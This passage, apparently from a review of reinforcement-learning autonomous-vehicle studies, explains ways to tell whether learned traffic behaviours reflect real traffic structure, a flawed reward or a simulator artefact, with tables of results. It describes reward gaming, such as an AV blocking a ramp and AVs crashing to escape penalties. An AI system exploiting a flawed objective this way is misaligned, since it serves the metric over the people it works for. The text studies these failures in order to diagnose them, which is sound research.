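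Researchers can also remove experiences from training. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) recorded every update while a simulated car learned to drive a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. They then repeated the training from the full record, from the record without any updates that involved a collision or other bad event, and from the record with those updates kept but their penalties removed. From 40 new starting positions, the car trained on the full record reached its goal 33 times, while the other two never reached it.

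In one example of this comparison, a car near a junction steered left and braked instead of driving straight on. With the full training, its learned value for steering left was 6.14 points higher than for going straight. When the researchers left out a single earlier experience, in which driving straight had taken the car off the road, going straight came out 1.49 points higher. When they removed only the penalty for that experience, steering left stayed ahead by 0.48. The experience therefore shifted the preference by 7.63 points, of which 5.66 came from the penalty and 1.97 from the rest of the experience, including the fact that leaving the road ended the run.

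This method separates what the designers put into the reward from what happened on the road, which is close to separating a flawed objective from real traffic structure. A single experience was enough to change 25 of the 47 decisions that Irfan and colleagues examined. The method is exact only because this car stored its estimates in a table. In a neural network, removing one experience can change the policy everywhere. Repeating a fixed record also leaves out the new experiences that a differently trained car would have had, which in traffic would include other cars' reactions.

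### Changing the drivers or the simulator

A behaviour that exploits one driver model should stop working among different drivers. Yan and colleagues tested this for their derived policy at the bottleneck, in which an AV near the merge waits while human drivers from the next lane go past. They kept the policy's two distances fixed and changed one setting of the simulated drivers at a time. The table gives results for the default settings and some of the changes, each averaged over ten runs at an inflow of 2,600 vehicles an hour.

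| Simulated drivers | Outflow without the rule | Outflow with the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,476 | 1,787 | 21% |
| Gentle acceleration and braking (1 and 1.5 m/s²) | 1,476 | 1,619 | 10% |
| Time gap of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 1,696 | 2,040 | 20% |
| Time gap of 0.75 s | 1,540 | 1,953 | 27% |
| Time gap of 1.25 s | 1,456 | 1,632 | 12% |
| Desired speed of 15 m/s instead of 30 | 1,463 | 1,679 | 15% |
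| Standstill gap of 3 m instead of 2.5 | 1,440 | 1,736 | 21% |

The benefit therefore does not depend on one exact set of drivers, but it shrinks with longer time gaps and gentler acceleration. Treiber and colleagues modelled German motorways with a more sluggish driver, whose time gap is longer and acceleration gentler than any tested, so the rule would probably help less there.

With a time gap of 0.5 seconds and no rule, the standard deviation of outflow between runs was 222 vehicles an hour, compared with 3 or less in every other case. Perhaps the bottleneck jammed in only some runs. If so, the problem that the rule solves depends on how closely vehicles follow each other.

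Yan and colleagues ran these tests only on the bottleneck, and with the hand-written rule instead of the learned policy. All the drivers still followed the IDM. Another simulator, such as Aimsun, would provide a stronger test because it would also change how cars merge, change lanes and avoid collisions.

When a policy fails in a new simulator, retraining it there helps to show why. If it learns the same behaviour again, the behaviour has a real basis and the first policy was fitted too closely to the old simulator. If it learns something else, the original behaviour was probably an artefact. A behaviour that transfers successfully may still be an artefact, because both simulators may contain the same wrong assumption.

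### Writing the behaviour as a rule

To write a derived policy, Yan and colleagues train a network over a range of traffic densities. They look through videos and time-space diagrams for behaviour that recurs at several densities. They then write that behaviour as a rule with one or two adjustable numbers and try every combination of values to find the best. The rule may use any information in the simulation, including information the learned policy can't observe.

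Two simple elements recur in these rules: settling at a constant speed, as on the rings and the figure of eight, and waiting until some condition holds, as at the bottleneck, the ramp and the crossing.

If the rule performs as well as the network, the researchers have probably understood what matters. If it performs worse, as it did at the crossing of two roads and on the two-lane ring, they may have missed something or tuned the rule badly.

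A derived policy is short enough to analyse and to move to another simulator. Its success does not show that the behaviour is good or that it would work on a real road. The simple rule "park on the ramp" would also reproduce the high average speed, and a rule that flashed the turn signal at the right moments would work in SUMO for the same reason the learned policy does.

### Deriving the behaviour from theory

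Theory can show that a behaviour does not depend on the details of one program. Korbmacher and colleagues' proof about the buffer car does this for the ring. If a theory predicts no benefit but a simulation shows one, the benefit may be an artefact, or the theory may leave out something important.

Li and colleagues analysed the AV that weaves between two lanes and derived upper limits on how uneven the traffic can become. A low limit guarantees smooth traffic, but a high limit does not prove that traffic is unstable, because the actual unevenness could be far below it. The theory is therefore stronger evidence that the successful switching times work than that 8.5 seconds fails. The evidence for that failure comes mainly from simulation, and they leave explaining it to future work. They also assume that traffic settles into a repeating cycle, which they checked in their simulations.

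A prediction made before an experiment is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. For example, the bargaining model predicted a benefit from separate lanes before anyone trained the AVs that sorted themselves into separate lanes.

### When more than one explanation is right

A policy trained on a flawed objective often causes harm by exploiting real traffic structure. Merging cars slow a motorway, and ramp meters help by controlling that effect. The AV on the blocked ramp exploits the same effect, but its reward includes no incentive to ever let the ramp traffic go. An accurate simulator would not fix this. Likewise, the large gaps that AVs left in training for Interstate 24 did absorb waves, but the early rewards gave too little weight to keeping up with traffic.

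An objective and a simulator can also cause a problem together. The AVs that crashed to escape further penalties would lose that incentive if the crash penalty were large enough, or if the other penalties continued after the crash. Since either change would be enough, it makes little sense to single out the reward or the early end of the run as the real cause.

To separate two suspected causes, researchers can vary both. On the blocked ramp, the suspects are the average-speed reward and the possibility that the average leaves out cars waiting to enter. Four sets of training runs would cover the combinations:

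| | Waiting cars left out | Waiting cars counted at 0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| **Average speed** | Blocking expected | Depends on the length of the queue |
| **Commute time** | Waiting time hidden, so blocking is possible | Merging expected |

These entries are predictions. If AVs blocked the ramp only in the top-left cell, both causes would be necessary. If they blocked it in the whole top row, the reward alone would be enough.

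Whether an objective is flawed can also depend on whose interests it is meant to serve. A reward for short individual journeys describes what a passenger wants, but it is a poor proxy for a city that wants less congestion. Experiments can measure who gains and who loses, but they can't determine whose objective the AV should have.

### The tests applied to each case

A dash in the table below means that the main studies of that case report no such test. The largest gap is in the column for other drivers and simulators, where few behaviours have been tested beyond a change of settings.

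| Case | Reward changed | Action removed | Drivers or simulator changed | Derived policy | Theory | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AV calms a ring | Behaviour stays | Waves until the policy takes over | Works with added noise, less steadily among rougher drivers | Slightly better than the network | Wave instability, buffer-car proof | Real structure |
| AVs form a tight convoy | — | — | Similar platoon in a separate simulation | — | Gap arithmetic, buffer-car proof | Real structure, but the gain may depend on a safety setting |
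| AV leads a line round a figure of eight | Behaviour stays | — | — | Close match | Line fits within one loop | Real structure |
| AVs hold back at a bottleneck | — | — | Rule gains 10–27% among varied drivers | Match at most inflows | — | Real structure |
| AVs make room before a ramp | Works with outflow alone | — | — | Match | — | Real structure |
| AVs act like a traffic light | — | — | — | Falls short | — | Probably real structure |
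| AV calms the next lane by signalling | Inner lane stays jammed with a selfish reward | — | — | Slower without the signal | — | Simulator artefact, at least in part |
| AV weaves between lanes (designed, not learned) | — | Less harm if it closes the gap before leaving | — | A designed rule from the start | Variance limits, partly fitted to simulations | Real structure, if other drivers stay in lane |
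| AV blocks a ramp | Goes away with commute time | Goes away with a penalty on unusual actions | — | — | Break-even share of stuck cars | Flawed objective |
| AVs and humans sort into lanes | — | Less sorting with SUMO's lane choices | — | — | Bargaining model | Unsettled |
| AVs choose poor routes | Better with marginal cost | — | — | Trained AVs lose to a fixed rule in three towns | Best pattern known on the toy network | Failed learning, plus some conflict of interest |
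| AVs smooth a motorway | Crashes and largest gaps go away | — | Similar speeds on the road, smaller savings with lane changes | — | — | Real structure, but the benefit on the road is uncertain |
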